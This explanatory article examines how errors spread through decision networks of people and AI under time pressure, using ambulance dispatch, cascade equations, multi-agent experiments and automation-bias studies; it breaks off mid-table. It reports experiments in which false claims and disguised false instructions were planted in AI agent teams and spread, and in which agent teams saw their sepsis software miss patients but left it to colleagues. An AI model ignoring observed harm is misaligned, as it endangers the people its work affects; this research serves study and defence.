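# How errors spread through decision networks of people and AI under time pressure

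## Decision networks of people and AI, and why time matters

A decision network is a set of linked steps, each of which takes in information and passes on a judgement or an action. Emergency services, hospitals, trading firms and armies all use such networks. People once took nearly every step, but AI systems now take some and advise people on others. Each step's output is the next step's input, so an early mistake can affect much later steps. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews failures of joint work between people and AI in fields from journalism to defence, and describes errors that grow as they pass between systems and become hard to detect or to attribute to anyone. A cascade is a series of failures in which each one after the first is caused at least partly by an earlier one. Many of these networks also work under time pressure, which affects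 both how many errors a step adds and how many it catches.

### A small example: ambulance dispatch

Suppose an AI system transcribes emergency calls and ranks them by urgency. A dispatcher sees an AI risk score beside each call and confirms or changes the ranking. The leader of an ambulance crew then reads the order and decides what to do.

The chain is simplified, but its parts exist. *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, says that the 911 centre of Orleans Parish, Louisiana, uses AI for triage, translation and transcription. The news article *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that software from the Danish company Corti listens to all of the city's 911 medical calls and prompts dispatchers to send some callers to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance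 right away.

Each step in the chain is a decision node. The transcribing and ranking software is an AI node because it runs without a person. The crew leader is a human node. The dispatcher and the risk score together make a hybrid node, because the output depends on both and the next node receives only the joint result. The links between nodes also vary a good deal. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, point out that two AI systems can exchange messages fast and almost without loss, while a link between an AI system and a person carries only what the person has the attention to absorb.

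A node can introduce a fresh error, which is a mistake on correct input, such as when the caller says "not breathing" and the software writes "breathing". Speech recognition still makes many such errors on emergency calls. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews 18 studies. In one of them, the best of three speech recognisers had a word error rate of 42%. In another, which used simulated French calls, a system tuned to that kind of speech reached 16%. Most wrong words do no harm, so these figures are not the rate of wrong decisions, but they give a sense of how many errors the first node can pass on. A node can also pass on an error it received. Its catch rate is the probability that it notices and corrects such an error.

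### The arithmetic of one node

Let e be the probability that a message is wrong, f the probability that a node makes a fresh error on a correct message, and c its catch rate. Then

e_out = e_in × (1 − c) + (1 − e_in) × f

The first term counts wrong messages that the node misses, and the second counts right messages that it spoils. Suppose the AI system ranks 10% of calls wrongly, and the dispatcher has c = 0.6 and f = 0.05. The dispatcher misses 4 of every 10 wrong rankings, which leaves 4% of all calls ranked wrongly, and spoils 5% of the correct rankings, which adds 4.5%. The total is 8.5%, and the dispatcher introduced more than half of these errors. If haste cuts c to 0.2, with f unchanged, the missed errors rise to 8% and the total to 12.5%, which is higher than the AI system's original 10%.

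What happens if the message goes on through many such nodes? Setting e_out equal to e_in and solving gives the level at which the error stops changing:

e = f / (c + f)

Each node multiplies the gap between the error and this level by 1 − c − f, so in a long chain the starting error has almost no effect on the final error. With f = 0.05, the error settles at 7.7% if c = 0.6 and at 20% if c = 0.2. The table is for a message that starts out correct.

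| Nodes passed | Error if c = 0.6 | Error if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 7.4% | 11.6% |
| 5 | 7.7% | 15.3% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 18.9% |
| Long chain | 7.7% | 20.0% |

At the first node, a low catch rate does no harm because there are no earlier errors to catch. The harm builds up at later nodes, so it is easy to miss when testing nodes one at a time. Time pressure may well also raise f, the rate at which nodes introduce new errors. If it doubles f to 0.10 while the catch rate c is 0.2, the error rate at the end of a long chain is 33%.

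The same expression also shows when an extra check is worth having. A node improves a message only if the incoming error is above f / (c + f). Below that level, the checker introduces more errors than they correct.

All this assumes that nodes are identical, that a node which catches an error also corrects it, and that errors are independent, meaning a node's chance of catching an error does not depend on why the previous node missed it. Real chains violate each of these assumptions. For example, a dispatcher may notice a wrong ranking but be unable to recall the ambulance. Independence is probably the weakest assumption, because nodes that share a model or a source tend to fail on the same cases (correlated errors). *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) gives the example of one model making the same misleading recommendation to many members of a team.

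The equation predicts accuracy well where its assumptions roughly hold. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) independently derived it for language models that revise their own answers. The researchers asked a model a question, fed its answer back and asked again, and repeated this for five rounds, showing the model only its latest answer each time. From the first round alone, they estimated how often the model kept a right answer (1 − f) and how often it corrected a wrong one (c), then used these rates to predict accuracy in the later rounds. The predictions closely matched the results across eight models and eight sets of questions. When the researchers artificially raised or lowered the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same, as the equation predicts. These conditions favor the equation, though, because they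 involve no people and one model asked repeatedly is about as close to a chain of identical nodes as anyone will get.

A Swedish trial illustrates the equation in a case where people make the final decision. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,245 occasions when more low-priority patients were waiting than there were ambulances. On about half of these occasions, chosen at random, software marked the patient with the highest risk score. The dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and chose a patient. The ambulance went to the sickest patient, judged by the first vital signs taken afterwards, in 68.3% of cases with the mark and 62.5% without it. Random choice would have sent it to the sickest patient in 55.7% of cases.

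Staff followed the software's choice 80.9% of the time. The AI node was wrong in 27.8% of cases, and the error rate after the human step was 31.7%. On this task, people's corrections did more harm than good on balance, although staff still did better with the software's advice than without it. The comparison deserves some caution because the team thought of it after the fact, the main result only just reached statistical significance, and Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias. It is still evidence against assuming that a human check can only help.

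### Time budgets

The time budget of a decision is the time from when information arrives until the decision can no longer be changed. A check that takes longer than this cannot affect the decision.

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, timed such a decision in Copenhagen. Their software analysed emergency calls and raised an alert when it detected a possible cardiac arrest. The decision has no fixed deadline, but the chance of survival falls with every minute without chest compressions. In the 654 confirmed arrests compared in the trial, the software produced its result about 80 seconds into the call on average. Dispatchers reached their conclusion at a little over 100 seconds, and those who gave instructions for compressions started at about 150. An alert could therefore save roughly 20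 seconds.

In practice it saved none. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 93.1% of cardiac arrests, against 90.5% for those who did not. Chance could explain that difference, and the dispatchers who saw the alert were no faster. Over all calls, the software recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did (85.0% against 77.5%), but fewer than one in five of its alerts was right. A dispatcher had 20 seconds to decide whether an alert was right, with a frightened caller on the line.

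The Swedish dispatchers had more time, and used less of it when they had advice. The median time from the start of the comparison to sending the ambulance was 202 seconds without the software's mark and 96 seconds with it. The trial doesn't show whether the extra 106 seconds went to idle discussion or useful checking. Since accuracy went up with the mark, losing that time did little harm, at least in this case.

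Having plenty of time does not help if nobody uses it to check for errors. Callers whom Seattle's dispatchers send to the nurse line may wait hours for an ambulance, which in principle leaves hours to discover that one of them was sent there by mistake. Beekman found that the city does not track these waits. In 2022, before the AI prompts began, one such caller waited more than ten hours, never received care and was later found dead at home. The prompts started in December 2023, and the fire department says they increased nurse-line calls by 32%. It has no figures to share on whether callers do better or worse, so f and c for this chain are unknown.

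### Tight coupling and "normal accidents"

Short time budgets do the most harm under tight coupling, where one step follows another so fast or so rigidly that there is little room to intervene. The American sociologist Charles Perrow made the idea central to the study of accidents, starting with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A lamp in the control room went out, which showed only that the command to close the valve had been sent. The operators thought the valve had closed, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow concluded that "The system caused the accident, not the operators", a line that *High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog post on the debate, takes as typical of his view.

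Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) turned this into a general theory about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see. A tightly coupled system has little slack for stopping to work out what has gone wrong. A university is complex but has that slack, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple enough that engineers can foresee how it could fail. When a system has both properties, operators need time to understand a failure but don't have it. A major accident then becomes almost inevitable in some settings, according to AHRQ's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a page from the US agency for health-care research.

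Perrow also thought that no organisation could solve this problem through better management, because tight coupling and complexity require incompatible forms of authority. In his view, tightly coupled systems need central authority and drilled obedience because there is no time to argue, but complex systems need people on the spot to use their discretion because no central authority can foresee every interaction.

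A group at Berkeley studied organisations that run hazardous, fast-moving operations for decades with very few serious accidents, among them aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The group came to call them high-reliability organisations. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, writes that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began this work in the mid-1980s, and that Karl Weick joined soon after. A carrier's flight deck has a strict chain of command, yet any sailor who sees a danger may stop the landings. Authority moves to whoever has the relevant knowledge and moves back afterwards. This is roughly the combination of central control and local authority that Perrow had ruled out.

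Accident records can't easily settle the dispute. Thirty safe years are consistent with Perrow's theory, because the accident it predicts is rare and may still happen. A defender of the theory can also argue that a safe system was less tightly coupled than it looked. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson accepts much of Perrow's diagnosis but is more hopeful that good design can deal with the problems he describes. The high-reliability cases offer some encouragement for networks that include AI, but their crews trained for years on equipment whose faults they knew, whereas an AI node's pattern of mistakes can change with a software update.

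AI can also make a network more tightly coupled without changing its planned connections. Hemmatian and colleagues argue that links between AI systems are so fast that a mixed network can be far more tightly coupled among its AI nodes than its wiring diagram suggests. They conjecture that such a network will gradually move towards the speed of its machines unless somebody imposes checkpoints at a human pace. Nobody has yet tested this properly.

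Time pressure can affect a decision in several ways. A person with 20 seconds checks less of each item than a person with three minutes, and may rely more on the machine's suggestion (automation bias), so c falls. Even if reviewers don't rush, items that arrive faster than people can clear them use up their time budgets in the queue. An automated loop may run many rounds before anyone reacts, and the human catch rate for those rounds is zero. An automated system may also hand over control to a person who must act before they understand the situation. These problems make each other worse. A growing queue gives people a reason to check each item less, and some of the errors they miss come back later as new items in the queue.

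## How errors pass from one AI system to another

In many decision networks an AI system's output now goes to another AI system before any person sees it. Most of these systems are language-model agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, look at the result and repeat. Several agents can divide up a job, and what one writes becomes part of the text the others work from.

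Suppose a city uses several AI agents to help run its ambulances. One agent reads an old notice and writes in the shared log that a bridge is closed, although it reopened last week. A second agent plans routes and sends crews the long way round. A third moves two ambulances across the river to make up for the longer trips. A fourth prepares a summary for the dispatcher. It finds the closure in the log, in the route plan and in the reason for moving the ambulances, so it reports that three parts of the system confirm the closure, even though all three depend on the same notice. By then the error is also harder to undo, because correcting the log does not change the routes or bring the ambulances back.

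### The adoption model

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this process. It defines an agent as having adopted a false claim if the agent's output states the claim or depends on it. By this definition, the route planner has adopted the false claim that the bridge is closed if its route makes sense only with the bridge closed, even if it never mentions the closure.

The model works in rounds. In each round, every neighbour that has adopted the claim gets one chance to pass it on, and β is the probability that a chance succeeds. If s_j is the probability that neighbour j has adopted the claim, then j fails to pass it on with probability 1 − β × s_j. The model treats the chances as independent, so it multiplies these failures together (∏ means the product over all neighbours) and subtracts the result from 1:

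probability of adopting the claim this round = 1 − ∏(1 − β × s_j)

With β = 0.3, an agent adopts the claim with probability 30% if one neighbour repeats it, 51% if two do and 66% if three do. The probability also reaches 66% if one neighbour repeats the claim for three rounds and the agent never drops it once adopted. The formula does not account for where the neighbours got the claim, so three agents that copied one notice have the same influence as three that each checked a traffic camera.

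Agents can also drop a claim, through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check. With δ as the probability of this in one round, the full update for agent i is

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β × s_j(t))]

The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and keeps it, and the second covers an agent that newly adopts it. In a one-way chain, β roughly corresponds to 1 − c in the earlier equation for a single node.

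While few agents have adopted the claim, it tends to spread if β × ρ is greater than δ. Here β is the rate per round at which one agent passes the claim to another, and δ is the rate at which an agent drops it. The網络's spectral radius, ρ, measures how strongly messages feed back through the network. It is 4 for five agents that all read each other and 2 for a hub that exchanges messages with four workers. So even if β is only 0.1, the five agents must drop the claim at a rate above 40% per round to keep it from growing.

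In a one-way chain, ρ is 0 because no message comes back. The rule therefore predicts no growth, but an error can still travel the length of the chain once and spoil a decision at the far end. The rule is a test for feedback loops, and Xie and colleagues offer it only as a heuristic.

To fit the model, the researchers ran teams of five agents for five rounds, 20 times per layout, and tracked a meaningless codeword planted in one agent's text. The best-fitting β was 0.92 for a chain, 0.67 for a hub with workers and 0.37 for a layout where every agent read every other. The low rate in the last layout gave little protection, because at that rate an agent with four neighbours that all repeat the codeword still picks it up 84% of the time in a single round.

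The fitted curves followed the data closely, but each had two adjustable parameters and only four data points to fit. Agents also have no reason to doubt a codeword. When the team refitted the model to logs of attacks that used false instructions, its typical error rose from 3–7 percentage points to about 17. The formula seems to describe the general shape of the spread decently, but its size much less reliably.

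### Layout and starting point

The same researchers also planted a meaningful false claim, a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, in the first agent's instructions. They tested teams of three or four agents, each built with one of six common software toolkits. With five of the toolkits, every agent had adopted the claim by the end of every run. With the sixth, an average of 89.2% had. Some teams included an agent assigned to review the work, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

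The layout mostly affected how fast the claim spread. In chains, it spread one agent at a time. In hub-and-worker teams, it reached nearly every agent once the hub repeated it, and in open group conversations it reached every agent within about three messages.

These figures come from close to the worst case, since agents are supposed to trust their instructions. When Xie and colleagues put a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final product. The clear exception was one toolkit on rule-bound calculation problems, where the claim got through in 47% of runs. Claims that the researchers disguised as legitimate got through in most runs with five of the six toolkits. So how far an error spreads depends heavily on how authoritative it looks. An honest mistake by a trusted upstream agent probably spreads more often than a bare claim but less often than a disguised one.

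In hub-and-worker teams, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. An error that began at the hub reached the whole team with both toolkits tested. An error that began at a worker reached an average of 9.7% of the team with one toolkit and 15.9% with the other, because it could reach the other workers only through the hub. If an error were equally likely to start at any agent in a team of one hub and three workers, it would reach an average of 32% or 37% of the team, depending on the toolkit, which is much less than in an open conversation.

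The hub is often also the planner, and a bad plan is hard to catch. Reid and colleagues point out that long-range planning has no ready answer key to check a plan against, and that early errors compound at every later step. If a worker faithfully carries out its share of a bad plan, checking that worker's output will not reveal a mistake.

A late correction almost certainly takes more work than an early one, but *From Spark to Fire* provides little direct evidence of this. When the researchers stepped in at the second, fourth and sixth steps, the team had accumulated 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated text. This measure grows with delay almost by definition. It shows how much text there is to clean up, but provides little evidence about whether agents resist the correction.

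### Screening messages between agents

Xie and colleagues built a defence that screens messages between agents without changing how the agents are connected. It splits each message into single claims and compares each one with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the defence returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite, up to a fixed number of times. Many claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it, and the operator chooses one of three modes for handling them. The fastest forwards them with a warning label, the middle one checks only those from influential agents such as hubs, and the strictest checks them all.

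The researchers tested it on attacks against three of the toolkits:

| Defence | Runs free of the false claim | Runs with a usable, clean result | Average time for such a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own output | 32% | 32% | 92 s |
| Screening, fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 150 s |
| Screening, middle mode | 93% | 91% | 180 s |
| Screening, strictest mode | 94% | 93% | 218 s |

In the worst combination of toolkit, attack and mode, only 58.3% of runs stayed clean, which the averages don't show. A rival defence that screened whole messages kept 79% of runs clean, but only 11% of its runs produced a usable result. Another, which restricted the routes messages could take, kept 76% clean and produced a usable result in 16%. Much of the apparent success of these two defences therefore came from stopping the work.

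The researchers then switched off parts of the strictest mode and found that detecting errors had almost no effect unless the system also stopped them. Without the step that blocks and returns messages, the system still looked for false claims and used nearly five times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) as a team with no defence. Only 3.1% of those runs ended clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

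Screening is slow for urgent decisions. It added between one and two minutes to a run compared with self-review, while the Copenhagen dispatchers had about 20 seconds to judge an alert. The checks also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and one may not be available in an emergency. If the checker mistakenly confirms a false claim, the system adds that claim to the record and then treats a true correction as the error.

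### When a chain reduces errors

A second set of experiments suggests the opposite. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three language models answer questions on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the question and all earlier answers before writing its own. They split every answer into claims and used reference facts and another model's judgement to score each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that had weaker support. Their amplification factor is the last answer's average score divided by the first's, so a value below 1 means that errors shrank.

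It was 0.84 for two models and 0.64 for three. The researchers followed individual claims from one model to the next. The next model corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, left 21% unsupported and made 7% worse. It deleted most of the rest. About 4% were correct claims that it spoiled or needlessly removed.

Part of the improvement probably comes from the order of the models rather than from the chain itself. Each model's average score in the main experiment exactly matches the average for one position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third. Llama 3 had the lowest score of the three, so a chain that ends with it will appear to correct errors.

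A separate test that varied the answering order gives a cleaner comparison because it scores the same model in different positions. GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 when it answered first and 0.326 or 0.338 when it answered last, where lower is better. The score fell by about a fifth, so earlier answers seem to have helped, though less than the headline factor suggests.

Accuracy, measured as agreement with the reference facts, also fell slightly in three-model chains, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because later models cut correct details. A single model that first looked up documents scored worse on unsupported claims (0.352, against 0.272 at the end of the three-model chain) but was more accurate, at 0.815. For a correct and complete answer, new information may help more than another round of revision.

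Errors shrank here but took over whole teams in the other experiments, most likely because the later models here had their own knowledge of the subject. A model that reads a wrong statement about photosynthesis can compare it with what it learned in training, so its catch rate is well above zero. An agent can't learn from training whether a particular project moved its data last month, or whether a bridge in this city is open today. The claim's authority also differed, since it arrived as an instruction in one study and as an earlier answer to improve on in the other. The two studies differ in too many ways to separate these explanations. Still, urgent decisions tend to depend on local and recent facts, so the experiments in which errors took over whole teams are more relevant to them.

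### Independent and coordinated teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on whether it is safer to keep agents apart so that they can't pass errors to each other. The study tested 260 combinations of model, task and team layout, giving every team the same total budget for reasoning. In the independent teams, agents worked alone and a final step pasted their results together without comparing them. In the centrally coordinated teams, one agent handed out the work and checked what came back. Other teams debated among themselves, or combined a coordinator with direct contact between workers.

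The study's best-known result is that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold under central coordination. These figures estimate the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. The agents in the independent teams exchanged no messages, so the 17.2 figure cannot describe errors spreading from agent to agent. The teams' success rates differed much less. In this table, the failure column gives each team's failure rate divided by that of a single agent.

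| Team | Tasks solved | Failures relative to one agent | Extra-work factor | Reasoning turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Coordinator plus direct contact | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

Independent teams failed about 18% more often than one agent working alone. Adding a coordinator brought the failure rate back down to the single-agent level, but took nearly four times as many turns. After Kim and colleagues controlled for the other differences between teams, the extra-work factor by itself was not significantly linked to success.

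The averages hide large differences between tasks. On financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions in parallel, a coordinator raised success from 35% to 63%. On a planning task in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, a coordinator cut success from 57% to 28%. Coordination also made teams less likely to forget earlier information, but it introduced new errors. Workers misread messages or clashed over who did what in 1.8% of cases with a coordinator alone, and in 12.4% when they could also contact each other directly.

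Together with the planted-error experiments, this suggests that the hub is the best filter in a team but also the place where a mistake does the most harm. A coordinator that checks its workers can stop their errors from spreading, but in these layouts nobody checks the coordinator.

### When no agent takes on the problem

A team can also do harm when no false statement passes between its members. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs either to one agent or to a manager agent with eight programmer agents, all running on the same Claude model from Anthropic. One job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible on the data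 supplied, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two models.

If eight agents each had an independent 11% chance of catching such a problem, at least one would catch it about 60% of the time, by the same 1 − ∏ formula as in the adoption model. The advantage of having more agents disappears if each one leaves the checking to someone else. Psychologists who studied bystanders in emergencies called this diffusion of responsibility.

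The researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether anyone ran the finished software on real data, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Some agents saw the failure but decided that it was a colleague's responsibility or did not need fixing. This is partly a side effect of agents sticking to their assigned tasks, which people generally want them to do.

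Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task. This is good evidence that these behaviours caused the gap, but not proof, because the researchers observed the behaviours and did not assign them at random.

On a second programming task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, which could be due to chance. Teams noticed harm in 7% of runs on this task, compared with 27% on the sepsis task. Something other than diffusion of responsibility must explain most of the recommender gap.

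Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. They added reviewers for each programmer, had programmers review each other, and had the manager review everything, with and without an explicit focus on safety. They also told every agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, and in another version required programmers to report concerns to the manager. None of these remedies reliably closed the gap, though a group chat helped some models on the sepsis task.

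Two changes worked better. One made a single programmer the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change anyone's code. The other had the manager write a safety specification for everybody before dividing up the work. The table gives the average gain over an ordinary team across all five models, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught or of recommended articles free of misinformation.

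| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 4.3 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (could be chance) |
| Lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The lead and the specification seem to work differently. A lead made the team test and fix more, while the specification left testing almost unchanged and appears to have made each programmer's own choices more cautious. Together they were the most reliable remedy on both tasks, although they closed only about two-thirds of the average gap on the recommender. In a third set of tests, where agents wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of Opus 4.1 teams above those of a single agent.

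A higher score does not always mean better work, because the goals were in conflict. Software that treats every patient would catch every case of sepsis, so a higher score partly reflects a different choice between safety and cost. The experiments also covered only Claude models. Results on one test predicted results on another poorly, which may be the most awkward finding for anyone who runs such teams. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, on the recommender.

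## How a hurried person passes on or catches an AI error

In many networks, a person sees an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. How many errors that person catches depends on how they use the output. An ambulance dispatcher might listen to the caller, judge how urgent the case is, then compare that judgement with the AI risk score. If the two disagree, the dispatcher either accepts the score or checks further, perhaps by asking another question. A dispatcher in a hurry may look at the score first and never form a separate judgement.

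Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when software labels a heart attack as a panic attack and the dispatcher accepts the label. An error of omission is missing a problem because the software did not flag it. Haste probably makes omissions especially likely, because nothing prompts the dispatcher to check. If software flags 10 calls out of 100, checking each of the other 90 for 20 seconds takes half an hour. But most experiments measure only errors of commission, so there is little evidence on omissions under time pressure.

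### What the catch rate consists of

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of someone who chooses between their own answer and an AI system's on a question with two possible answers. With a small adaptation, it splits the catch rate c and the fresh-error rate f into two factors each:

c = (chance that the person's own answer is right when the AI is wrong) × (chance that they keep it)

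f = (chance that the person's own answer is wrong when the AI is right) × (chance that they keep it)

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports all four numbers for a task in which participants judged pairs of faces and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. When the AI was wrong, their first answer was right 74% of the time, and they kept it in 84% of those cases, so they caught about 62% of the AI's errors (c). When the AI was right, their first answer was wrong 11% of the time, and they kept it in 41% of those cases, so they wrongly overrode about 4% of its correct answers (f). By the break-even rule f / (c + f), this human check improves the result only if the AI is wrong in more than about 6.5% of cases.

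Haste can lower c through either factor. A person with less time may judge less accurately on their own or give up a correct answer more readily. But someone who accepts more of the AI's advice also keeps fewer of their own wrong answers, so f can fall too. If the AI is usually right, overall accuracy may stay the same or rise even though the person passes on more of the AI's errors.

### A model of quick choices

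Psychologists often describe quick choices with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until the running total reaches one of two thresholds, one for each answer. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), a study of what people expect from AI help, describes the model's three basic parameters: the drift rate (how fast the person gathers information), the distance between the thresholds (how much evidence they require) and a fixed time for perceiving the question and making the response.

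Haste brings the thresholds closer together, so the person decides sooner but noise is more likely to lead them to the wrong answer. In a common extension of the model, the starting point can also move toward one answer, which then needs less evidence to be chosen. AI advice might have this effect.

Let v be the drift rate towards the right answer, a the distance between the thresholds, and z the distance from the starting point to the wrong threshold. With the amount of noise set to 1,

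probability of a wrong answer = (e^(−2vz) − e^(−2va)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

Suppose that v is 1 and that haste cuts a from 2 to 1, which shortens the average unaided decision by about 70%. Suppose also that advice moves the starting point by 0.3 towards the answer it supports. The error rates are then:

| | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 12% | 6% | 23% |
| Hurried | 27% | 8% | 62% |

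The head start is the same size in both rows, but it covers more of the distance when the thresholds are close together. A hurried person therefore gains more from good advice than an unhurried person does, and loses far more from bad advice.

Advice could instead act like extra evidence and change the drift rate. If wrong advice lowered v from 1 to 0.6, the unhurried person would again be wrong 23% of the time, but the hurried person would be wrong only 35% of the time. So whether haste makes bad advice much more dangerous in this model depends on how the advice enters the decision.

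The evidence on this head start is indirect. *Residual Information of Previous Decision Affects Evidence Accumulation in Current Decision* (2016) found that the model fitted choices about visual motion better when a person's previous decision could shift the starting point. In *A race to belief* (2025), people chose between AI and human informants, and their preference showed up in the drift rate. The starting point stayed almost neutral, at 0.52, where 0.5 favours neither side. Neither experiment studied hurried people responding to AI advice, so the head start is still a hypothesis.

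### Experts with ten seconds per image

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts, 15 of whom had more than 15 years' experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI prediction beside each image. Half of the images in each round came with a 10-second countdown, although experts could still answer after it ran out. The predictions came from a working AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the rest.

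The AI improved the estimates overall, reducing the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the timer and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

The researchers counted cases of automation bias using a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum a sample needs for one genetic test. An estimate on the wrong side of it could lead to a wrong decision about testing. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI (7%), an expert moved from the right side of the cut-off to the wrong side after a wrong AI prediction. In 29 cases, an expert moved from the wrong side to the right side after a correct one. By this count, the AI made the yes-or-no decision worse slightly more often than it made it better, even though it made the estimates more accurate on average.

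The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't measure the share of AI errors that got through. It also leaves out cases where the expert and the AI were wrong together. Some of the reversals may be ordinary variation between two readings of the same image, since nobody rated the images twice without AI.

These reversals were equally common with and without the timer, at 19 out of 280 judgements each. But a sample this small can't rule out a meaningful effect of time pressure. The margin of error on the difference is roughly 4 percentage points either way, and probably somewhat more because the same 28 people made all the judgements.

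The reversals did appear more severe under the timer. In those cases, the final estimate was off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference statistically, and with only 19 widely scattered errors in each group, it could easily be due to chance.

There is better evidence that experts relied more on the AI under the timer. The researchers scored reliance from 0 (the expert ignored the AI) to 1 (the expert adopted its answer). An expert who first said 20%, saw a prediction of 40% and then said 30% would score 0.5. The average score rose from 0.48 without the timer to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. But the score doesn't account for the direction in which an estimate moved, so less stable estimates under the timer could account for part of the rise. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

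### Advice that matches a person's own mistake

A person who has already made the same mistake as the AI has little reason to check the AI's answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2025), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, studied this confirmation bias, apparently using the same set of judgements. They selected cases where an expert's first and final estimates were both wrong, and compared how much weight the AI's prediction had in the final estimate.

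When the AI erred in the same direction and its prediction was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate, the prediction had a weight of 0.60 and the expert's estimate had a weight of 0.25. When the two were further apart, the prediction's weight was 0.43 and the estimate's was 0.47. Experts were also more confident when the AI agreed with them, averaging 3.87 on a five-point scale compared with 3.24 when it didn't.

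The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but it seemed to weaken it. Their measure of the link between experts' agreement with the AI's advice and their acceptance of it fell from 0.65 to 0.56 under the timer. They suggest that hurried experts accept AI advice more or less regardless of whether it fits their own view, so automation bias partly replaces confirmation bias.

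That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers did not test whether the drop from 0.65 to 0.56 was larger than chance would produce. The weights are also hard to estimate when the two numbers are close together, because a final answer near one is also near the other. The experts' confidence is easier to interpret, and it suggests that a shared mistake can leave a person more confident in a wrong answer.

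### When the advice comes first

Larger experiments have used members of the public. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), online participants prescribed medicines to fictional aliens by working through sets of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The researchers defined over-reliance as the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that a participant followed.

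In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between periods with and without timers. Among those who saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle, over-reliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that chance could explain. Participants who had worked under a timer kept working fast after it was gone, which made the two conditions harder to compare.

The second experiment therefore assigned each of its 316 participants to work either with timers or without them throughout. The timers showed a suggested time of 60 seconds per puzzle, but participants could take longer. The table leaves out a group that saw a mixture of formats.

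| AI help | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
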